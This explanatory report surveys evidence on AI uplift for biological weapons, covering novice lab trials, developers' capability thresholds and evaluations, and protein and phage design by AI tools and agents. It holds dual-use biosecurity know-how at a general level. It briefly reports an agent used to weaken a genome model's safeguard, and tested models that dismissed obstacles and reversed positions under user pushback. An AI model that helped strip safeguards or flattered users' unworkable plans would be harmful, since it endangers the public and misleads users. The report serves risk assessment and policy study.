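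The organisers expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, and 153 people would have been enough to detect that gap. At the lower completion rate that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to reliably detect a doubling from such a low rate.

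The trial is good evidence against the very large effect that its designers expected, but weak evidence against a doubling. A doubling would matter because it would also double the chance of completing every step of an attack. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumed a ten-point rise in laboratory ability in his model of bioterrorism. Based on the trial's completion counts, that rise is at or beyond the upper edge of what is plausible for these tasks, these AI models and eight weeks of work. His scenario could still come true with better AI models.

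Five of the 76 people in the internet group completed all three core tasks with no AI and almost no training, which suggests that such work is not closed to beginners. METR counts this baseline among the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed widely about it.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome before anyone had seen it. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16, although the groups were too small for the differences between them to be reliable. In relative terms, the virologists expected AI to raise success by about a third, close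 to what the pooled analysis later estimated for the core tasks. Their main error seems to have been overestimating how well beginners would do without AI.

### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls these two trials the field's most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory with measurement. Although participants in both used many of the same models, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy in the computer trial but barely changed how many novices finished the tasks in the laboratory trial.

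Manual skill seems to be only part of the explanation. Keeping cells free of contamination, or judging by eye whether they are healthy, depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn more easily by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But growing cells requires a lot of this skill, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Most people failed the other two core tasks, and one of those, assembling DNA, begins with a design problem that someone can solve at a desk.

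The models gave bad advice on that problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right DNA pieces. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four others used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

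The success rate was 41 percent among people with a sound design, compared with 16 percent overall. If all 60 people who started had used a sound design and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who solved the design problem were probably also more careful at the bench. Still, the reanalysis weakens the view that the trial shows a lack of tacit knowledge still stops novices, because more than half of those who started failed at the design step, where better advice could have helped them.

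Weak prompting made this worse. Experts write the questions in tests like the Virology Capabilities Test and include the relevant details in the right technical terms. A beginner may not know which details matter, when an answer is wrong, or what to ask next. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. This may be only weak evidence against the idea that more or better prompting would have helped, because people whose experiments are failing have more reason to ask for help.

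The participants with AI seem to have noticed the models' limits. Between the second week and the eighth, they came to see the models as less helpful, while participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

### Newer models

The strongest objection to relying on the Active Site result is its age. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and many more have followed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. These improvements are directly relevant to two of the three explanations for the gap. They help less with manual skill, though a model that interprets photographs and raw results well can help there too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* tests some of that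 ability with 100 new tasks built on the raw data of routine experiments.

Asking new models the questions from an earlier trial is an inexpensive way to update its results, but it cannot show whether a beginner would have followed the better advice or what would have gone wrong next. That would take another trial, and no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the work.

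After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters did not expect a repeat to turn out very differently. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would finish if the trial took place in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Their previous forecasts had been far too high, so they may have overcorrected. They also made the new forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis showed how many of the failures began with bad advice. Given that reanalysis, a result well above 11 percent in the next trial should not be surprising.

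### Whether the trial studied the right people

Another objection is that paid volunteers are not attackers. They worked for an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and they were forbidden to study the tasks at home. They also had only 156 hours, while a determined person could spend years on the work. Still, they took the study seriously, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Unlike an attacker, they didn't need to hide or to find a laboratory and materials, and they worked on simplified versions of some tasks and never had to join them into one continuous project. These artificial conditions bias the success rates in both directions, and it is hard to tell which bias is larger.

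They may distort the estimate of uplift less than they distort the success rates, because both groups worked under the same conditions. But uplift could easily change over a longer period. If AI mainly gets people further along, as the step-by-step results suggest, eight weeks may have been too short for that lead to turn into finished work. If AI mainly saves time, though, someone with years to spend needs it less.

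Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, because the beginners who matter most for security are unusually able and persistent, and a group of 77 might contain one such person or none. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped some kinds of people more than others, but they could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks.

Some critics argue that researchers should not concentrate on novices at all. Trained scientists can already do the manual work and recognise bad advice, so AI might make them dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. METR partly agrees. It notes that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one way AI could cause harm, and it calls for pilot studies of experts to begin now, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. The case for studying novices is that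 there are more of them, and it is stronger if the work is easier than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that it is easier, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They warn against treating inexperience as a form of security.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

A model's high test score points to a real-world risk only if its answers make a person more capable, that person completes real tasks, the tasks add up to a weapon, and someone wants one. Turner's review, which draws on hundreds of papers, is mostly about the gap between what the tests measure and real-world risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about the earlier conditions, noting that researchers have often not established that accuracy on written tasks predicts success in a laboratory.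 It adds that developers can tune a model to do well on a test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

The tests also become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models quickly reach top scores on the published tests, and that it is hard to say what this means because the tests leave out so much of real work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks, which specialists also consider the most relevant to real danger. But progress among the most capable models is uneven. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from its predecessors.

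SecureBio, whose researchers helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, defends such tests as the best cheap and repeatable evidence available. Its *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* compares them to the laboratory stage of drug development, which comes before trials on people. It also points out that a bad score can be reassuring, because a model that clearly lacks some piece of knowledge is unlikely to pass it on. But models now outscore experts on most biology tests, so those tests no longer offer that reassurance. A trial is then needed to find out how much the models help people without laboratory training.

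METR thinks cost does not justify running so few laboratory trials. The Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars, compared with an estimated 0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and 2.9 million for another widely used set of biology questions. Rerunning a test on each new model costs very little, but METR argues that most tests become too easy for new models within months. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether people are still interpreting the quick tests' results correctly. On that schedule, some models would be in use for months before a laboratory trial covered them. METR accepts this delay where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do once it has released the model's parameters.

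Even a clear result would change estimates of risk less than one might expect. Before learning the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the chance of a major disease outbreak caused by people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. This counted accidents as well as attacks, and "major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, they gave a median of 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their original estimate. That seems reasonable, since an attack requires many other steps and some outbreaks would be accidents that didn't involve novices.

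METR also warns that trials may underestimate how much AI helps, because users learn slowly and other companies can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. It therefore advises AI companies to develop safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them. The classifiers that block dangerous biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for proof would have to start that work when the danger was already present.

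## How much AI helps trained scientists, and how developers rate current models

Few people are trained scientists, but each one starts far closer than a beginner to being able to carry out an attack. They have manual skill and can recognize bad advice, and many also have a laboratory, supplier accounts and an innocent reason to order materials.

The same relative improvement adds much more risk per specialist than per beginner. If AI doubled everyone's chance of success, a specialist who started at 20 percent would gain 20 percentage points, while a beginner who started at 0.1 percent would gain 0.1 points.

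Novices, however, far outnumber specialists. A reader's comment on *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares 300 million Americans with 200,000 PhD biologists. If both groups were equally willing to attack, the biologists would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as the average American. In Righetti's model, experienced biologists are ten times as willing to try as science graduates. A similar ratio between biologists and the general public would lower the figure to 150.

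For a single piece of laboratory work, the gap is probably smaller than that. In the Active Site trial, five of 76 beginners completed the core tasks without AI, so even an expert who never failed would be only about 15 times as likely to succeed. Those beginners were mostly students, and the general public would do worse. But if the work had two independent stages, each with a gap of that size, the expert would be more than 200 times as likely to complete both, so the overall gap again depends on the number of stages.

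The post's author replies that timing matters too. Experts can use a new ability as soon as a model has it, so uplift among experts gives early warning of what beginners may manage later. This makes expert uplift worth measuring even if beginners are the larger danger overall.

A model that mostly repeats published science may still help experts, partly by filling gaps outside their own speciality. Specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, repeatedly told Anthropic that it helped most in the fields they knew least. One warned that this could be partly an illusion, because people miss errors in fields they don't know. If the help is real, a virologist could use AI to cover the other specialities that a weapons project needs.

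### Trials with PhD biologists

As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts appears to have been published, although METR has called for pilots. The existing trials with experts assess written plans. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, using AI raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of ten among the 50 participants with doctorates and 0.25 points among the 50 students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the larger gain among participants with doctorates is consistent with the idea that experts get more out of a model.

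Anthropic ran two more trials with Mythos Preview, recruiting biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. In the first, the biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview not trained to refuse harmful requests. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

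The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group's procedures were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. None of them was complete, and the best contained two critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable.

A procedure with four fatal errors still fails, just like one with seven, so reducing the number helps only if the user can find and fix the rest, which these biologists apparently could not do. Working alone with extra tools, the model averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts, which suggests that its human partners added little. Someone with hands-on experience of this technique might have added more, and in a real project, failed experiments would also reveal some errors.

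In the second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic attack. Outside experts judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and heavily dependent on the model's help. They also noticed that the model built on users' unworkable ideas when it should have questioned them. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group, so this trial can't measure uplift.

Specialists in virology and biodefence did better in a separate exercise, consistently reaching largely feasible scenarios with the model's help. Anthropic assumes that such specialists could have found a credible route anyway, so it pays more attention to how much they thought the model had helped. SecureBio's staff scientists reached a similar view of an OpenAI model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", but adds that people still had to make up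 for the model's limited judgement. This assessment was also based on experts' impressions rather than a controlled comparison.

The evidence that AI helps trained biologists write better plans is fairly good, but nobody has measured whether it makes them more likely to succeed in the lab, where good advice could help them most because they can act on it.

### What the thresholds mean

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before they have results from such a trial. The largest ones do this by defining *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protections.

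Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the world's few leading specialists, whose absence is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team could take a new weapon from design to use without recruiting one.

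OpenAI's thresholds are similar. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, a model is "High" if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. A model could therefore become Critical through autonomy alone, which is not part of Anthropic's definition. (A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

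Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category. Its latest version adds "tracked" levels below the "critical" ones. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, once a model reaches a tracked level, the company must assess the risk and take proportionate measures before the model reaches a critical level.

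The wording matters because the companies write the thresholds themselves and can change them. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, CB-2 meant "significantly" helping actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, on a literal reading, many models already helped such teams significantly by making them more productive. It said it would probably revise the text, and the current definition depends on whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist.

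The new definition made one part of the test harder to meet and another part easier, because it no longer requires damage far beyond COVID-19. The old wording was probably too vague to use. Still, when a company redefines a threshold that its models may already have crossed, its verdicts become harder to compare over time, even if it explains the change openly, as Anthropic did.

### The sequence of verdicts

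In 2024 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI thought its models gave much help with biological weapons. By April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had reversed its assessment. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse. Anthropic calls this a precaution, because the model's better test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training. OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent two months later, also as a precaution.

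The main decisions by the two companies since then run as follows:

| Date | Model | Could help people with basic training make known weapons? | Could give experts the help they need for new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule it out | No |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Yes, as a precaution | No |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, as a precaution | No, but added protections anyway |
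| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Yes, as a precaution | No |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes, as a precaution | No, but kept the added protections |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, as a precaution | No |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes, as a precaution | No |

Google DeepMind has been less alarmed. In November 2025 it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical level for these weapons (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). That model is now more than a year old, so the judgement is weak evidence about the company's current model, Gemini 4.

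Anthropic's estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards has also risen slightly. It rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview and "low but not negligible" for Mythos 5.1. Some of the difference may come from who could use the models, because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 as a worked case

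Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows in detail how a company reaches such a verdict. Anthropic offers the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards.

The written tests on known weapons strongly suggest that the model is very knowledgeable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' 0.221. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These scores barely differ from those of its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross the CB-1 threshold, but treats it as if it does.

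To assess the risk of new weapons, the company tested whether the model could design biological molecules. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished data on pieces of RNA and asked the model to predict how well other pieces would work and to design better ones. Fifty-seven people from the top of the American job market in this field had tried the same task. Mythos 5.1 did better than three quarters of them at design and nine tenths at prediction, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human. In a second task, the model had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Using only its own knowledge, it outperformed a specialised protein model applied in a simple way.

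Anthropic considers these abilities necessary for designing a new weapon but not sufficient. The verdict on CB-2 therefore depended mostly on exercises with people.

In one evaluation, experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Of the three chemists, two compared the new model to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0.

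In another exercise, this one defensive, five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

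This result looks closest to CB-2, because generalists with AI nearly matched specialists with AI. But every team had the model, so the only evidence of how much it contributed is the participants' own opinions. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and a flaw that graders miss on paper may ruin an experiment. The specialists did notice that two parts of the strategy conflicted, which the model had not mentioned.

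Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to design a new or enhanced agent. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory work and logistics. The fellows reported that they had to rely on their own training to phrase questions so that they produced useful answers.

The model's faults were much the same in all these exercises. It produced overly optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles, then readily reversed its position when users objected. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and others that turned out to be guesses. The model almost never invented references, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. It rarely produced a new idea and kept returning to the same design however people prompted it.

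Most of these faults are more of a problem for people who know less. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. This supports the view that current models multiply existing expertise, and fits the novice trials, in which beginners often followed bad advice. The model's lack of originality also holds back experts, and it is the main reason to doubt that the model could lead to weapons worse than known ones.

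Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2. It was uncertain partly because the experts had worked with an earlier version, without refusal training, that may show the faults more strongly than the released model. The company nevertheless kept the wider limits on sensitive biological research it had introduced with Mythos 5.

The next model, Mythos 5.2, received the same verdict in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes Anthropic's results, reports another planning exercise in which no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans made with the less capable Opus 5.5. The models are therefore saving more time, though the plans remain poor.

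### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relies more on fixed pass marks. For its High threshold, it compares a model with experts on four sets of questions about practical laboratory problems, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra passed three. One of those passes depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The model answered 63 percent of that set correctly, short of the required 80 percent, but OpenAI counts every refusal as correct to find the highest score the model might be capable of, which raised the score to 90 percent.

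OpenAI tested for the Critical threshold with four prediction tasks based on unpublished experiments, covering proteins, viruses entering cells, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. Astra fell short on all four, and on most by a wide margin.

OpenAI's pass marks are matters of judgement, based, it says, on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. One of its tasks, also from Dyno Therapeutics, resembles Anthropic's test with the harmless gene therapy virus. Astra scored 0.528 on this task, far above the 0.288 of a simple method using a protein model but below the pass mark of 0.600. Anthropic sets its pass mark at the performance of such a protein model, and Mythos 5.1 passed. The scores are not comparable because the two companies gave their models different data, but Astra would also have passed if OpenAI had set its pass mark where Anthropic did.

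### Criticism of the verdicts

The most obvious weakness is that the important judgements come from few people. The three members of the chemistry panel gave ratings from 0 to about 3 on a scale that ends at 4, so replacing one member could change the result. The virology test gives much more consistent scores, but the leading models now score too high for it to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found in 2025 that automatically graded questions made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. As those tests become less useful, the decision depends more on small panels.

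It is also unclear what result would have changed the verdict. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but he asks how high the numbers would have had to be and doubts that this method will catch the decisive step in advance. Anthropic partly answered that question for Mythos Preview, saying it would treat a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2. The system card for Mythos 5.1 uses the same scale but gives no such rule. Restoring the rule would take little effort and make the verdict easier to check.

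The tests may also underestimate the models. On the RNA task, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). At the prices Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists for the newer model, a million tokens costs at most 40 dollars, much less than hours of a leading specialist's time. When Anthropic allowed 24 hours and twice as many tokens, and supplied reports from earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. OpenAI acknowledges that its own results are a lower bound for a similar reason.

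More computing power would probably raise the design scores, but poor judgement and lack of originality kept the model below CB-2. Anthropic says that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even when users made a persistent effort. The short time given to people is more worrying. They had sixteen hours, whereas the well-resourced team that CB-2 is about could work with a model for months and build tools to compensate for its weaknesses.

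The last complaint is that no independent body checked the conclusion. Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA task in Anthropic's tests, and independent experts graded the crop exercise. But the system card includes METR's outside findings on automated AI research and nothing equivalent for biology. OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before release with the biological filters switched off, and SecureBio published its own results. SecureBio has also reviewed one of the broader risk reports that Anthropic publishes every few months, so an outside review of the evidence behind each major verdict looks feasible.

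None of these criticisms gives a reason to think that Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-2. The experts' reservations were consistent across several exercises and models, and even the sharpest critics tend to accept the verdict that it falls short. The criticisms do show that the method might fail to detect when a future model reaches CB-2.

### What "cannot rule out" proves

When a company says it cannot rule out that its model would give dangerous help, it is describing the limits of its tests. It would be reassuring if the model clearly failed them, but a pass doesn't show whether the model could give dangerous help in practice.

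Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous when most harmless models pass too. Suppose one model in five could really help a beginner make a weapon, and all of those models pass the tests. If 20 percent of the harmless models also pass, a model that passes has a 56 percent chance of being dangerous. If 80 percent of the harmless models pass, the chance is only 24 percent, barely above the 20 percent before testing. The second case is closer to the current situation, because nearly every new frontier model now does well on the virology questions.

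The many "yes, as a precaution" entries in the table are therefore closer to one decision, repeated for each new model because nobody has found a reason to reverse it. They are not mounting evidence that novices can make weapons with AI. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies could still change its High rating. The Active Site trial could not justify such a change, because it was too small and tested models much weaker than today's.

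"Cannot rule out" is a sensible rule for deciding on protections, because blocking some biological questions unnecessarily does limited damage, while a missed danger could kill millions. But it misleads people who take it for a finding. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 states that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Someone who reads this will think the company has shown it, although the detailed text describes it as difficult to say with full confidence.

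By contrast, Anthropic does claim to rule out that Mythos 5 has reached CB-2, based on faults that its experts observed. This is a stronger claim and needs better evidence, since a fault may disappear in the next model or with a more skilful user. Anthropic added protections anyway, which suggests that it does not want to depend on this verdict alone.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes that decision as a sign that two thresholds are too few. It proposes keeping them as red lines and adding warning levels between them, each tied to a specific bottleneck that AI has eased. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are a step in this direction. A warning level for finding errors in laboratory procedures, for example, would be easier to test than a threshold for replacing a world-leading expert, and a company could decide in advance which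 protections go with it. The company would still need a laboratory trial with trained scientists to know whether the bottleneck had eased.

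## Biological design tools, AI agents and automated laboratories

Chatbots are trained mainly on text, so most of the information they can give about biology has already been written down. A weapon worse than any known one, the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, would require knowledge that nobody has written down. Biological design tools might supply some of that knowledge because they are trained directly on biological data.

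### How a design tool works

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order, called the protein's sequence, largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. A genome is also a sequence, written in four chemical letters. Natural sequences follow patterns because evolution discards most sequences that don't work. A model can learn these patterns much as a language model learns grammar, by predicting hidden or upcoming parts of millions of sequences. Other tools learn from protein shapes that scientists have measured.

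A trained model can then generate new sequences that follow the same patterns. Most would fail, so researchers use other models to predict which ones might work, have a company make those, and test them. They can feed the results back into the model and start again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, someone has to make and test a design to find out whether it has any practical value, or any of the dangers a model predicts.

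Much protein design work concerns *binders*, small proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find some that worked, but recent methods require testing only tens to hundreds (Shanehsazzadeh 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*).

General-purpose models can now do part of this work without being built for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound, including at least one for each target. GPT-6 models also rewrote the binding parts of six small antibodies,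 and 128 of 182 new versions (70 percent) bound. The second task was easier because it began with antibodies that already worked.

GPT-6.2 designed the binders' shapes, but specialised models turned those shapes into amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported a 19 percent success rate, but on different targets, so the comparison is rough. Binding is also only one of the things a useful protein has to do. A newly designed toxin could harm the people exposed to it more than known toxins do, but as a protein it could not multiply or spread from person to person.

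### From one protein to a whole virus

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, announced that AI had designed complete genomes for working viruses. The viruses are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria, and the researchers hope to use them against antibiotic-resistant infections. The journal *Science* published the study in August 2026, and Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, generated thousands of candidates. The team chose nearly 300 and built 285, of which 16 (5.6 percent) multiplied and killed bacteria. Some killed bacteria better than the natural phage did in direct competition, and a mixture of them worked against bacteria that had become resistant to that phage.

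This is a bigger achievement than designing a protein. Kovac explains in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that a virus's genes affect one another, and a single change can make the whole genome fail. But the team relied heavily on natural genomes. It used a well-studied phage with a very small genome as a template, and the models had been trained on the genomes of more than two million other phages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later study in which all the viable genomes Evo 2 produced were close to known ones, but adds that limited novelty does not remove the safety concern.

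The experiment also did not show that AI can predict how a virus would behave in people. The developers had deliberately excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from the training data. More fundamentally, a scientist can quickly see in a dish whether a phage kills bacteria, but no such test exists for an epidemic. Whether a virus spreads depends on how it multiplies in the body, how it passes between people, and people's immune responses and behavior. Scientists cannot ethically run experiments on people to measure most of this, and animals are imperfect substitutes.

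Needing several properties at once makes the problem much harder. Suppose a tool had a 10 percent chance of getting any one property right, roughly GPT-6.2's success rate with binding, and a design needed five. If the chances were independent, one design in 100,000 would succeed. In reality the properties interact, so improving one may spoil another. By the same arithmetic, one design in 32 would succeed if the chance for each property rose to 50 percent, so progress could look slow for years and then speed up.

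Some sceptics think biology limits how dangerous a virus can be. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that viruses tend to be highly lethal or highly contagious but not both, since one that kills its host quickly has less chance to spread. She calls this trade-off very hard, though not impossible, to get around. Smallpox is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because it spread readily between people and killed around three in ten of those infected. The trade-off is evidence that most changes to a virus would make it less successful, but it is weaker evidence that no worse virus could exist.

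*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, as of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests. This is reassuring about open science but not about secret weapons programmes, which would not publish their results.

Some scientists also worry about mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, but living things generally use only one. Bacteria built from the opposite forms might escape immune defences and spread through people and ecosystems. Nobody has made such bacteria, but scientists estimate that it might become possible within decades. AI could shorten that time, but current models are poor at predicting how mirror-image molecules behave because they have so little data to learn from. In December 2024 a group of scientists called for a moratorium on research aimed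 at making them.

### What coding agents change

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in the GovAI article *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI agents are breaking down the old division between chatbots, which help beginners, and design tools, which help experts. Agents are language models that can write code and carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent can run a design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it, and it lets an expert try many more designs.

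Shanehsazzadeh's study, published by Anthropic in August 2026, is a detailed test of this. Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, had to design binders for 16 target proteins. A human operator gave them the target names, basic facts about the targets, a computing budget and a deadline of 24 or 48 hours. The agents made all the design decisions without human involvement. They read the research, decided where on each target a binder should attach, installed and ran the design tools, and ranked 30 designs per target.

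Two contract laboratories then made and tested the designs. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Across the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 percent) bound, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of those targets. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open design competition. That comparison probably overstates Claude's advantage a little, because its reading material included reports on earlier competitions.

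The agents relied on about 16,000 words of instructions for running such a project, a third of them scientific guidance and the rest mostly about managing time, money and teams of sub-agents. Anthropic revised the management parts over several trial runs until the agents worked reliably. Much of the expertise therefore still came from an expert, who had to write it down only once. Anthropic has published the instructions, and all the design tools are open source, so Shanehsazzadeh concludes that any laboratory could run a similar project. A single-target project had a computing budget of 10,000 dollars.

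This is strong evidence that people can delegate specialist design work to agents, at least for binders. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so for harder design problems. The agents could rank their designs well because good models exist for predicting whether two proteins will bind, but no comparable model exists for predicting how a virus would spread.

Righetti and colleagues worry more about agents altering design tools or building new ones. In one small test, an AI engineer with no biology training used a coding agent to weaken a genome model's safeguard in a weekend, though the authors think the result adds little danger today. Building a new tool can also take less work than expected. Three graduate students took four months to build an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's leading tool for predicting the shapes of biological molecules. Agents could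 shorten that time further. In SecureBio's mid-2026 tests, GPT-5.6 excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools, which suggests it already has some of the necessary engineering skill.

### Contract laboratories and robots

An attacker who mainly lacks hands-on skill might try to pay someone else to do the laboratory work. This already works for harmless proteins. In the Claude study, the two contract laboratories received sequences and returned measurements, so nobody at Anthropic had to make or test a protein. Anthropic staff chose the targets, set up the accounts, placed the orders, interpreted the results and restarted the agents when a session crashed.

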